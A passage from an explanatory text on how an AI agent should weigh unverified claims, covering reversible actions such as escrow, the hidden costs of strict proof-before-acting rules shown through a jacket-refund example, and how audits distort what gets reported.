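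An agent can often avoid the dilemma by making the action reversible. It could take the database offline for 30 days before deleting it, which uses some storage but gives anyone who needs the data time to object. It could also put a payment into escrow, an account that holds the money until both sides have met their conditions. These measures reduce *L*, so the agent can act on weaker evidence. They don't help when waiting could cause irreversible harm, as when someone reports a gas leak. Refusing to act without proof may then be the most dangerous option.

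### What a strict rule costs

A rule that forbids acting without proof costs more than the price of the checks. Suppose the jacket inspector charges $3 and takes four days, each day's wait costs the shop $1 in goodwill, and the inspector is unavailable in 2% of cases, which the gate then refuses. The real cost per request is about:

$3 + $4 + 0.02 × $19.40 ≈ $7.39

The full cost of a check is more than twice the $3.60 average loss from false claims, although the fee alone is less than that loss. Some checks take milliseconds and others take days, so faster evidence may be worth more to the shop than cheaper evidence.

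An agent that refuses requests for lack of evidence will turn away some honest people more often than others. A customer who lost the receipt, or whose bank doesn't issue signed records, is no more likely to be lying than one with perfect paperwork. Such customers may spend time and money on proof that has no other use. *Giving and Receiving Advice* (Sobel, 2013) describes the same kind of waste among workers who pay for unproductive education to convince an employer. A check that takes each customer an hour but costs the shop nothing will look free in the shop's accounts.

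Strict rules can also draw attention to whatever is easiest to measure. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that a trader facing checks may report less, or more cautiously, to avoid saying anything an audit could contradict. The checked claims then become more accurate, but the risk manager learns less. Similarly, a shop that refunds a jacket as soon as a courier scans the return has reliable evidence that the customer sent back a parcel, but none that the jacket is inside. Opening a random sample of parcels would cost more than relying on the scans, but the shop would learn how often parcels contain what customers say they do.
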